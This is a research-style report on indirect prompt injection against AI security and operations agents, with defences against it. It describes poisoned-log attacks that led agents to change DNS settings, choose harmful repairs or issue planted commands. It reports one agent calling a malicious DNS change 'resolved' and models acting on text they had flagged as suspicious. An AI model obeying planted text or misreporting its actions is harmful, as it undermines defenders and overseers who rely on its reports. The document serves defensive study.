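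Without defences, the attack succeeded in three of eight scenarios. In one of them, the system blocked the network gateway, the device that connects the network to everything outside it. An attacker could use this to cause an outage, but it is the opposite of an exemption because the firewall lets less traffic through. The block would also be easy to notice because staff would lose their connections, whereas an exemption causes no disruption that anyone would report.

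Nguyen's attack types include "detection suppression", which would most naturally cover an exclusion or suppression rule, but a success of that type could also mean that the system closed an alert or failed to block something. The published abstract identifies only one of the three successes, the gateway block, so it doesn't establish that the system created an exemption.

With Nguyen's full defence, none of the eight scenarios ended in a hijacked action. The defence requires every detail of a privileged action, such as the address in a blocking rule, to come from a trusted field with a record of its origin, not from the model's free-text reasoning. Nguyen acknowledges testing only one model in one installation. Three scenarios came out differently with the defence, all in its favour. If the defence had no effect, all three would favour it by chance one time in eight. The experiment is therefore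 better evidence that planted log text can affect a firewall than of how often it will or how well the defence works.

The same kind of attack could open a hole in the firewall only if the system's tool can allow addresses as well as block them.

### A coding agent that changed DNS settings

Tenet Security, a start-up that sells protection against hijacked agents, demonstrated an attack called Ghostjacking at the DEF CON conference on 9 August 2026. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the demonstration used the coding assistant Cursor connected to Cloudflare, which filters and delivers web traffic for other companies. One connector let the agent read logs of requests that Cloudflare's firewall had blocked, and a second let it change the customer's Cloudflare settings. After reading the logs, the agent changed the domain's DNS records,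 which tell browsers and mail servers where to send traffic. The attacker could then receive the domain's web and email traffic.

Tenet also tried the attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running Sonnet 4.6, and it worked in nine of ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 56% to nearly 100%. The agent changed the DNS settings and then reported the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. An employee who read only that report would think the agent had fixed a problem.

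These agents were doing a security team's work, reviewing firewall events at an analyst's request. They had permission to change the settings and used it. No firewall rule changed, so the attacker gained no exemption, but the effect on the defence is similar. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) explains that the firewall keeps running but becomes irrelevant because the attacker has rerouted the traffic. The DNS change is arguably a loosening change, since the firewall inspects less traffic than before.

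Tenet also attacked agents connected to Datadog and Sentry, two services that developers use to monitor errors. In the Datadog attack, Claude Code ran the attacker's program and gave away cloud credentials. In the Sentry attack, Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, read a false error report and presented the attacker's suggested fix as its own finding. A coding agent relied on that finding and ran the attacker's program. In a SOC, a triage agent that can't change settings could similarly pass a false approval to another agent or a playbook that can.

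Reports differ widely on how many companies are exposed. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare setup, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies. Infosecurity Magazine says that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable. That claim seems to rest on market share, since 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. A Cloudflare customer is exposed to the DNS attack only if it has connected an agent that can read the blocked requests and change the settings, so Tenet's count is better evidence of exposure than market share.

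Tenet reported its findings to the three companies in June. It says they fixed what they could before the talk, but that none of them can patch the underlying problem. The problem arises wherever an agent trusts the outside data it reads and can act on it.

### Agents that chose harmful repairs

Some companies use agents to keep their software running. When a website starts returning errors, the agent searches the logs for a cause and recommends or carries out a repair. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tested whether an outsider could choose the repair. They gave the agents access to logs, performance measurements and a command line, and deployed them on three sample applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site. The attacker could use only the applications' public interfaces.

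The attacker wanted the agent's repair to add an untrusted software source, return a service to a version with known security flaws, or weaken the configuration, for example by removing encryption from health checks. In 180 trials with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the agents' answers matched the attacker's aim 90% of the time. A match counted as a success whether or not anyone carried out the repair. The researchers used another model to judge whether the answers matched, and found no mistakes when they checked about a tenth of the trials by hand.

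The planted text gave a believable cause for the fault and a matching repair. When the researchers tried ten standard prompt injections instead, none worked, even against the combination of agent, model and application that had been easiest to attack. In more than half of those trials, the agent recognised the text as malicious. An agent can therefore reject planted commands and still accept a false explanation.

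The believable text also consistently evaded three tools for detecting prompt injection. Attacks using it succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% of the time against GPT-4o. Both models are old by late 2026, so newer ones may resist it better.

Agents often added true details to the attacker's false explanation. In one case, the agent looked up the exact version of the server software, which the planted text hadn't mentioned, and included it in its diagnosis. Pasquini and colleagues warn that such details make the repair more convincing to anyone who reviews it. An agent might support an exemption request in the same way, for example by adding the laptop owner's correct name to a false claim that the IT department had approved a program.

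Of the three repairs, weakening the configuration is the closest to an exemption. It succeeded 88% of the time, the same rate as adding the untrusted software source and slightly below the 93% for returning to a flawed version. The agents apparently didn't treat it as much more suspicious than the other repairs. However, the settings belonged to the applications, not to a security tool, and no trial involved a request for an exclusion, an allowlist entry or a suppression rule.

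The researchers expect their attack to work on AI-run SOCs too, but they didn't test one. Their defence replaces text from outsiders with neutral labels before the agent reads the logs, and it stopped every attack in their tests. It may suit SOCs less well. An operations agent can usually find a fault without that text, but a security agent often needs it to judge whether an event was an attack.

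### Commands that the test intercepted

In Shah's LogJack tests, the agents tried to run commands, but the test software intercepted them, so no setting changed. Shah tested each of the eight models five times on each of 32 attacks hidden in cloud data. An attack counted as successful only if the model's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one. Shah also recorded any other dangerous commands and ran the same models on harmless logs for comparison.

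| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command after harmless logs | Issued the planted command when told not to make fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
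| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

After reading poisoned logs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of trials. It issued no dangerous commands after reading harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. This matters for exemptions because any exclusion that covers the malware would help the attacker, even if it isn't the exact entry they planted. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often after harmless logs as after poisoned ones, but with poisoned logs, more than half of the trials that produced a dangerous command produced the planted one.

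Models sometimes acted on an attack even after recognising it. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one planted command as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, but it still issued the rest, which would have changed a live setting. Devstral justified another planted command on the grounds that the solution was documented in the logs.

In LogJack, Shah counted changes to cloud firewall rules as dangerous commands but didn't report how many of the commands were firewall changes, so the results don't show how often a manipulated agent would open a firewall.

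Sonnet 4.6 issued none of LogJack's planted commands but followed Tenet's planted text in nine of ten attempts. The tests differed in the agent software, the available tools and what counted as success. LogJack also used a fixed set of hand-written attacks, whereas an attacker can revise the text after each failure. Tenet showed in a separate laboratory test that one AI agent could revise its attacks on another this way, learning from each refusal what wording the target would accept. A score of zero on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who adapts.

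### Would an exemption be harder to obtain?

Researchers have considered attacks that would make an agent loosen a detection rule. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies attacks on the information that agents store and use later. One of its example goals is to make a company's SOC wait for 50 failed logins, instead of five, before it raises an alert about password guessing. The agent would also record the change as a risk decision, so anyone who checked later would find a legitimate-looking reason for it. Listing this goal doesn't show that any agent made the change. Tests of a defence called Agent-Lock also include requests to be allowlisted.

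An exemption could be easier to obtain than the actions in the other experiments, because adding an exclusion for a noisy program is routine, unlike a drastic step such as redirecting a company's email. The agent may even have instructions to look for false alarms and propose exemptions, in which case the attacker would be asking for something the agent already does.

On the other hand, the coding agents in these tests had broad access to command lines or cloud settings, while a security agent might have only a few narrow tools. A model might also treat a request to weaken a defence as a warning sign, although the results for weakened configurations suggest that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 seldom did when the request came with a plausible reason. To settle the question, researchers would need to give the same agent the same kind of planted text and compare how often it creates an exemption with how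 often it takes another action.

### What happened at the 90 organisations?

In April 2026, VentureBeat reported in a headline that adversaries had hijacked "AI security tools" at more than 90 organisations. The number comes from CrowdStrike (2026), which had instead referred to "legitimate GenAI tools" in a press release that February, and said that attackers had exploited them by injecting malicious prompts. OODA Loop's brief on the VentureBeat article repeats the headline, but its text also refers to "legitimate AI tools".

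CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes how, in August 2025, an unidentified attacker uploaded malicious packages for Nx, a system for building software, to npm, a public library from which developers download code. The packages used AI command-line tools already on the victim's computer, such as Claude and Gemini, to generate commands for stealing login credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious code.

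The AI tools were therefore general-purpose assistants on the victims' own computers, not security agents. The attack also differed from the indirect injections described above because the attacker's program was already running on the computer and could prompt the AI tool directly, without waiting for an agent to read a poisoned log. CrowdStrike's figure counts customers whose systems ran the malicious code, and doesn't show how many of the AI tools complied. The company's account doesn't mention any exclusion, allowlist entry or suppression rule.

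The incident still shows that criminals will use a victim's AI tools when they find them, but it provides little evidence about whether attackers can persuade a security agent to change a defence.

### Has it happened in a real attack?

In the closest real attack in CrowdStrike's report, attackers hid text in a phishing email to confuse an AI system that sorts suspicious messages, which made the email more likely to escape detection. CrowdStrike describes this as one reported case and says such techniques haven't yet worked consistently at scale. If the attack succeeded, it got one email past the system, whereas a standing exemption for the sender would have let later emails through too.

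The same report describes two other attacks on AI systems in 2025. In one, criminals exploited a flaw in Langflow, a platform for building agents, to steal credentials and install malware. In the other, a fake version of an email service's connector forwarded users' emails to the attacker who had published it. Neither attack involved an agent that created an exemption.

Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026) reports that, before their work on Ghostjacking, researchers at Tenet got AI agents at more than 100 companies to run test code. The companies had set up the agents themselves, so this is better evidence about ordinary deployments than a laboratory demonstration. But these were coding agents rather than security agents, and the test code changed no security settings.

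None of these sources documents a real attack in which a manipulated agent created an exemption, but they are not a complete record of incidents up to December 2026. CrowdStrike's report covers 2025, and the statement that attackers had not yet exploited agents' write access at scale dates from April 2026. A case may have occurred since then, or may appear in a less prominent report.

Even if a complete search of public reports found no such attack, that would be weak evidence that none had happened. For an attack to become public, an investigator would have to find the exemption, which may have suppressed the alerts that would have led to it, and then trace it to planted text. The company would also have to publish the finding. If ten such attacks had occurred and each independently had a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance of seeing no public report would be 0.95^10, or about 60%.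 If each had a 50% chance, the chance of seeing no report would be about 0.1%.

The lack of reports isn't evidence of hidden attacks either. Few agents may have permission to create exemptions, since most built-in agents don't and companies have to connect other agents themselves. Criminals who already have administrator rights can also add exclusions directly, so they have little reason to try manipulating an agent that might ignore the planted text or report it.

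The number of real cases also depends on how many agents attackers can reach. If only a handful of companies let agents create exemptions, there might be no attacks even if every one of those agents were easy to manipulate. A company could then infer very little from the lack of incidents about the risk of giving its own agent that permission.

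## Which limits on an agent's permissions would prevent a harmful exemption?

The surest way to stop a manipulated agent from creating an exemption is to withhold permission to loosen security controls, both from the agent and from any playbook that acts on its verdicts. If a team grants that permission, ordinary software can check each exemption against an approval that the attacker could not have written. Narrow scope and automatic expiry limit the damage from a harmful exemption, but they don't stop the agent from creating one.

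### Restricting and loosening changes

When an agent wrongly blocks something, the people affected usually notice and call the IT department. An employee might be unable to open a program, or an office might lose its connection, as it would after the gateway block in Nguyen's test. A wrong exemption doesn't interrupt anyone's work, so the team has to look for it.

Changes that tighten restrictions can still do serious harm. *OpenSec* (2026) tested four models on incidents that included misleading evidence. GPT-5.2 took containment steps in all 40 of its incidents, and in 82.5% of those incidents at least one step was wrong. Only 37.5% of its containment steps came after it had fetched trusted evidence about the target. Isolating the wrong hospital server could do more harm than adding one bad exclusion. Agents are still better suited to tightening restrictions than to adding exclusions, because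 the errors surface sooner.

The NCSC suggests judging a permission by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, which avoids having to estimate how often injections succeed. An agent that can only block addresses could at worst cause an outage, while one that can edit exclusions could let an attacker edit them too. The NCSC also recommends safeguards that constrain the system's actions without relying on a language model.

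Two formal models set stricter conditions for expanding an agent's authority than for reducing it. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), authority can shrink at any time, but it can grow only with supporting evidence and only up to a ceiling that the user has set. The software grants only the overlap, P ∩ B, between the proposed authority P and the ceiling B. In *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026), a system can become more permissive only through a distinct event with its own authorisation and an auditable record.

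According to TechInformed, government agencies advise requiring human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and holding requests to delete logs until a person approves them. Removing an exclusion doesn't undo what an attacker did while it was in force, but exclusions might seem not to need approval under that rule because removing one takes seconds.

An action's name doesn't always show whether it tightens or loosens the defence. Killing a process sounds restrictive, but it loosens the defence if the process belongs to the EDR software. Deleting a file can also loosen it by destroying a log. A team therefore has to classify each change by its effect on the defence, which depends partly on the target.

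Barring the agent from making changes that loosen detection also leaves recurring false alarms unresolved. The agent can still close individual alerts, but a harmless program that sets off a rule 50 times a day will keep doing so until a person writes an exemption. If a firm had 30 such programs and each exemption took an analyst 15 minutes to write and check, the backlog would take seven and a half hours to clear. The agent could shorten that by gathering the evidence and drafting the exemptions. If nobody acted on the drafts, the team might eventually turn off a noisy rule.

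### A fixed list of permitted actions

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, describe a response system in which the language model can't write commands. It works in six steps:

1. Software on each computer sends events to a central manager, which groups related alerts into an incident.
2. A filter, which also uses a language model, checks the incident's text for injected instructions.
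3. The main model chooses actions from a fixed list and supplies an argument for each, such as an address, a process number or a file name.
4. The manager checks that the action is on the list and that the argument has the right form.
5. The manager inserts the argument into a command template and checks the finished command for forbidden programs and characters.
6. Software on the affected computer runs the command.

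The five named actions are blocking an address, killing a process, quarantining a file, deleting a file and disabling a user, all of which normally restrict something. The model would have no "exclude" action to choose, however convincing the false note in the laptop's logs was. But the system checks only the form of an action's arguments, so a company would need a separate rule to stop the system from killing its own security software.

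The list also has a sixth entry, a custom script that the manager builds from a template. Koutidis and colleagues don't specify which scripts a company may add. If a script excluded a folder, the model could choose that script and the later checks could let it through, because the action would be on the list and the folder name would be well formed. The permitted programs also include firewall tools, which can open connections as well as close them. The design therefore prevents exemptions only if every custom script is restrictive. Koutidis and colleagues say that other repairs, such as patching or undoing a configuration change, would need a longer list or human approval. Tuning noisy rules would too.

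A test of the filter used 200 hostile texts placed in log-like records and 1,000 ordinary log lines. Without the filter, a model asked to spot injections caught 50 of the hostile texts (25.0%) and wrongly flagged none of the ordinary lines. With the filter, the system caught 189 (94.5%) and wrongly flagged one line (0.1%). The median delay rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because text that passes the filter goes through three model calls, one after another. Using a smaller model to decide which texts needed the full filter cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but the system caught only 58.0% of the hostile texts.

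The hostile texts came from public collections of prompts for making chatbots misbehave, and some were disguised with encoding or look-alike letters. A short note claiming that the IT department has approved a program looks very different from these prompts, so the 94.5% figure is a poor guide to how many false approvals the filter would catch.

In a live test with 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, the model proposed 41 actions. Thirty-six would have correctly blocked the attacker's address. One would have killed a process but gave the wrong kind of identifier, which the argument check would have rejected. The other four would have blocked an address during an attack that used a stolen account, when the expected response was to disable the account. The system carried out none of the 41 because the testers had set it to require manual approval for every action, so the test does not show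 whether the automatic checks stop harmful actions.

Other designs also focus on restrictive actions. *AgentSOC* (2026) lists actions such as revoking a session, restricting privileges and requiring multi-factor authentication, and sends high-impact playbooks to analysts. The model in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) can choose to block an address, delete a file, kill a process or do nothing. Its prompt prohibits inventing other actions, but an instruction in a prompt is a weaker limit than a check in software. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden".

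*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) supports that warning. It had two models draft response plans for 200 real incidents at a financial-sector SOC. Adding policy rules to the prompt lowered one model's violation rate but greatly raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's. A separate program that checked the plans against the rules removed 466 actions that lacked the required approval, without reducing the plans' overlap with what analysts had done. None of the five actions available to the models was an exemption, so the result supports checks outside the model in general, not any particular rule for exemptions.

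### What Agent-Lock checks

Agent-Lock goes further than a fixed list by checking the evidence for an action. The design, which Addington presents in the February 2026 workshop paper *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, places rule-checking software between the agent and its tools. The software first removes text that looks like instructions from untrusted log fields and labels each field with where it came from. The model must then submit its action in a fixed format that states the target, the justification and the source of the evidence.

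The software compares the agent's request with company records of critical machines, staff roles, maintenance windows and approved changes. A high-impact action also needs evidence from a source with a high enough trust score. The software also checks sequences of actions. For example, if an agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds, it refers the request to a person.

Addington tested the design on 50 synthetic cases, running each five times. The cases were 20 real threats, 15 harmless anomalies, ten prompt injections and five forged logs that implicated the company's own machines. A violation meant the agent carried out a destructive or incorrect action.

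| Result | No guardrails | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action carried out against real threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Violations in harmless anomalies | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Violations in injections and forged logs | 22% | 18% | 0% |

In a separate test of the ten injections, eight succeeded when the provenance check was off and none when it was on.

Eight successes out of ten are hard to reconcile with the 18% in the table. The two tests should give similar results, because the agent still had to pass the format check when the provenance check was off. But even if all five forged logs had failed, eight successes would be 53% of the 15 adversarial cases. The 18% can't be a share of the 75 adversarial runs either, since 13 violations would be 17.3% and 14 would be 18.7%.

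The figures fit if the percentages are shares of all 50 cases. The 18% would then be nine violations, which could be the eight injections and one forged log. The format check alone would have failed in 60% of the adversarial cases, and the agent without guardrails in 73%. The paper doesn't confirm this reading, so it is unclear how much Agent-Lock improved on the alternatives, although no adversarial case succeeded against the full system.

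Addington also proves, under stated assumptions, that Agent-Lock will never carry out a disruptive action on a critical machine, such as isolating it or shutting it down. The assumptions include, among others, that the list of critical machines is correct and that the attacker controls at most one log record per decision. Excluding a folder on a critical machine disrupts nothing, so the agent could do this without breaking the guarantee.

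The sample provenance rule in the paper's appendix covers only requests to block an address and lets every other action pass. The tested rules presumably covered more, since Addington's injections included a request to be whitelisted. But a team that copied only the sample would have no provenance check on exemptions.

The sample rule also takes the source of the evidence from the request that the model wrote, so a manipulated model could falsely name a trusted source. *Bounded Loops* (2026) calls this kind of weakness self-attestation, where the party being checked supplies the answer, and recommends checking a value that the party doesn't control. Here, the software could look up the cited log record and read the source from it.

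*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) tested a related design that hides dangerous tools from an agent until a recorded value authorises their use. No injections succeeded when that value was genuine, but 25% succeeded when the attacker could forge it.

Agent-Lock's trust scores could also go wrong with exemptions. After each action, the software updates the score of the source that supplied the evidence:

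new score = (1 − η) × old score + η × outcome

A good outcome counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, and η sets how quickly the score changes. If η is 0.1 and a source starts at 0.5, nine good outcomes raise its score to 1 − 0.5 × 0.9^9, or about 0.81. A wrong block would soon bring a complaint and lower the score, but a wrong exemption might count as a good outcome because nothing visible goes wrong. The source that misled the agent would then become more trusted.

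### The source of the argument and the source of the justification

Several defences check where an action's arguments, the details the agent fills in, come from. Nguyen's defence requires each argument to come from a trusted field. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) bases the requirement on what each argument does, so a web page may supply the body of an email but not its recipient. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Tian, 2026) compares the source of each argument with a plan that the system derives from the user's request without access to outside data.

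These checks can stop a false block. If planted text persuades an agent to block the network gateway, the gateway's address may appear only in that text, in which case the software can refuse the block. An exemption for the attacker's own file is harder to stop this way. The EDR software correctly records the hash and folder that the attacker wants exempted, so both arguments come from trusted fields. Only the claim that the IT department approved the program is false.

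| Check | Blocking the gateway because of planted text | Excluding the attacker's file because of a planted note |
|---|---|---|
| Does the argument have the right form? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the argument come from a trusted field? | No | Yes |
| Did the justification come from a source the attacker can't write to? | No | No |

Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) provide the closest measurement of this gap in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They tested 50 attacks in which a trusted source supplied the wrong value. In one, the user asked to email their manager, but the agent took the legal team's address from the company directory. A system that checked only where a value came from let all 50 attacks through. A system that also checked what the user had asked for stopped all 50 and allowed all 50 legitimate tasks in the same test. But the benchmark supplied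 the user's correct intention, so the experiment didn't test how well a system could work it out.

An exemption often can't be checked against a specific request from the operator, who may have told the agent to reduce false alarms without naming any file. Approval to exempt a particular file then has to come from somewhere else.

The approval also has to come from someone entitled to give it. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) studied agents that choose between software packages. The attacker claimed in its own package's description that a rival package was no longer under development. This worked in all 72 cases, and again in all 72 when the experimenters labelled each description as its publisher's own statement. The agent repeated the label but still relied on the claim.

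Louck and colleagues conclude that software must check whether a speaker has standing to make a claim and enforce the result, because telling the model who is speaking isn't enough. A program would fail this check if it claimed that the IT department had approved something, but a malicious program that called itself a maintenance tool would pass, because programs are allowed to describe themselves.

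A change ticket, which records a planned change and its approval, is a suitable source for an exemption's justification. But outsiders can sometimes create tickets by email, so the software shouldn't rely on a ticket's text. It should read the approval and the approver's identity from fields that only the ticket system can set, and only after it checks who is logged in.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, show how such a check could work. Their software checks the claims in the model's explanation against facts held on a server. It refuses the action if they conflict, and sends it for review if information is missing or uncertain. If they match, the action still needs all the usual permissions. Zhu and Wang wrote 136 scenarios to test the software, and it let through none of the 96 clear contradictions among them.

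Even a genuine approval may not cover the exact exemption the agent creates. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 published flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after the facts had changed, for example because someone had rewritten the approved script.

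An approval for an exclusion should name the file or folder, the computers and the end date. It should work only once and lapse if the file changes. The software has to find all these details in a single approval. Otherwise, it might combine a valid approval from one ticket with a file hash from another and accept an exclusion that nobody approved.

This rule would also delay many harmless exemptions, because much of the software that causes false alarms never had a change ticket and those cases would still go to a person. An attacker who had stolen an approver's account could create an approval that looks genuine.

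### Narrow scope

Limiting an exemption's scope reduces what else it lets through. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined 5,336 file-path values in exclusions that SigmaHQ maintainers had added. A program without special rights could match 64.1% of them by choosing a suitable file name, while 33.0% named protected system locations. They recommend first reviewing the 12.3% that were both broad and easy for such a program to match. The 18.4% that were narrow and required special rights could be left alone.

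Software can check how broad an exemption is and how easily it can be matched, and refuse broad, easily matched ones before they take effect. This is more dependable than asking someone to narrow the exemption later. In one SigmaHQ rule, a maintainer excluded everything under the Program Files folders and left a comment asking users to replace the entry with the exact programs they needed. The published exclusion was still unchanged three and a half years later.

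Even limiting the agent to excluding one file hash on one computer wouldn't protect the employee's laptop, because that exclusion could be all the attacker needs to run the program there. But it wouldn't weaken protection on the other 3,999 computers at the hypothetical firm.

Many narrow exemptions can add up to a large gap. Agent-Lock limits how many disruptive actions an agent can take against a machine or account in a given period, and a team could limit exemptions in the same way. If an agent could create five exemptions a day and each lasted seven days, at most 35 would be in force at once.

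### Automatic expiry

Of the exclusion removals that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recorded in SigmaHQ, 52% came within six months of the exclusion being added and 76% within a year. Maintainers removed almost no exclusions that were more than about two years old. An exclusion stayed in force for an average of 978 days in its first three years (1,095 days). A 30-day expiry without renewal would reduce that to 30 days, or about 3% of the period.

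Expiry also brings back the alerts that prompt people to reconsider an exemption. But harmless alerts return too, and analysts may start renewing exemptions without looking closely.

An agent shouldn't be able to renew an exemption by itself, because the text that fooled it the first time may still be in the logs. A renewal should need the same proof of approval as a new exemption. The security product or a separate scheduled program should remove expired entries, so that removal doesn't depend on the agent. Expiry does little against a fast ransomware attack, but it can expose malware that has to stay hidden for months.

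### Rules that no agent may edit

Some settings are important enough that no agent should be able to change them, including log collection, alerts about new exclusions, protection for critical servers and the agent's own permissions. The same may be true of a detection rule that is the only one for an attack technique. SigmaHQ covers 329 attack techniques, and 84 of them have only one rule. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out that software could identify these rules and warn people when they propose an exclusion to one.

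Locking the rules isn't enough if an agent can edit the information they depend on. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), which examines the risk of letting agents draft policies that govern them, notes that changing how something is classified can alter a policy's effect without changing its text. For example, an agent barred from isolating critical machines might be able to relabel one as ordinary and then isolate it.

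Such labels therefore need protection too, as do the computer groups and trusted lists that some connectors can change. Agent-Lock treats any machine missing from its records as critical.

### Rule changes as reviewable code

An agent can also propose exemptions the way programmers propose software changes. It submits the new rule to a shared repository, where automatic tests run and a person compares the old and new versions. A separate system applies the change after approval, so the agent's account never needs write access to the security product.

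Addington recommends a similar process for Agent-Lock's own policies. Colleagues review each change, and the team replays past activity to see how the new version would have behaved. Each later decision is recorded with the policy version in force at the time. Emergency rules can take effect sooner, but they have an expiry date and the team reviews them afterwards.

Replaying past activity can reveal that an exemption would have hidden a known attack. It is much less likely to catch an exclusion for a new malicious file, because the old records may contain nothing that matches it.

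Exemptions can accumulate even when rules are kept as code, as they did in SigmaHQ. In 31% of the additions that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found, maintainers only added a value to an existing list. A tool that compares the structure of two versions of a rule would miss such a change, and a reviewer would see one new line among many similar ones.

The review page for an exemption should show its effects as well as its text. Reviewers need to know how many past alerts it would have hidden, how many computers it covers, whether another rule detects the same technique, and where the justification came from. They should also see changes to labels and lists, which may not appear in the rule.

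Approval of an exemption should apply only to the exact version the reviewer saw. *Subjects, Not Authors* ties each approval to a digital fingerprint of the agent's draft, so any later edit needs a new approval. This prevents an agent from getting approval for one exemption and deploying another, though a reviewer could still approve a harmful exemption that looks reasonable.

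## Can human approval and later checks catch a harmful exemption?

Human approval can stop a harmful exemption, but the approver needs evidence that the agent did not write. In one large experiment with a coding agent, reviewers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Later checks can find some of what approvers miss, but a check that looks only for unapproved changes will pass an exemption that someone approved by mistake.

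### What the approver sees

Suppose the agent investigating the employee's laptop needs a person's approval before it can exclude the program's folder. In its request, the agent says that the program is an internal tool, that the IT department has approved it and that the alert is false. The claim about the IT department came from the attacker's note, so an approver who sees only this request is judging the attacker's account as reworded by the agent.

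Reading the request more carefully won't help much, because it may be perfectly consistent. The approver needs a separate view that takes its information directly from the SIEM, the ticket system and the security product, without passing through the agent. For the laptop, the two might compare like this:

| | The agent's request | The independent view |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An internal tool set off a false alarm | The original record of an unfamiliar program contacting an outside server |
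| Approval | The IT department approved the program | The claim appears only in a log entry that the program wrote, and there is no matching ticket |
| Scope | Exclude the program's folder | The folder and all its sub-folders, on 4,000 computers, with no end date |

A person approving an exemption needs to see who could have written each claim in the raw event, because the attacker's note is part of that event and could fool a person too. They also need to see the exemption's exact scope, because a short request can have wide effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that uninformative approval prompts, which show a command but not what it will do to the files, contributed to 31 of them.

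*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. An approval page could therefore show the event and its sources first and the agent's recommendation last. It could also let approvers edit a request, for example to reduce an exclusion from 4,000 computers to one without sending the request back. Some agent software already allows such edits, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

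A second AI model can also check requests, but the agent's account can mislead it in the same way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker for the company's coding agent that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the data it has read. This keeps the agent's explanations and any text planted in that data from influencing the checker's decision. In a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the checker missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

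Exemptions would be harder for this kind of checker to judge. If the operator has only told the agent to reduce false alarms, that instruction doesn't show whether anyone approved exempting a particular file. The checker would also need the approval record from the ticket system.

### How carefully people review agents' requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

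Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with its automated checker, which blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught only six that the checker allowed, so using both would have blocked 943. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a security analyst would be. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

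In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the coding agent's prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. A team might get more careful reviews by presenting an exemption as a plan, with its evidence and scope, instead of as another yes-or-no prompt. However, people may reject plans because they prefer a different approach, not because they have noticed a danger.

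Reviewers did better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the overreaching ones.

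Another group first set rules for each kind of action: allow it, ask each time or never allow it. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They saw fewer prompts than the first group, so reducing the number of prompts doesn't guarantee more careful review. The two groups' rates aren't directly comparable, though, because people who had banned a kind of action never saw prompts for it. Participants also approved 24 of 56 actions they had earlier said the agent should never take. They reported feeling in control under every design, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that the review works.

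The two experiments may have had different results because bad requests were more common in Yan's. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day went too far, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous prompt among many harmless ones. The actions and participants also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. A security team reviewing exemptions is in a situation closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

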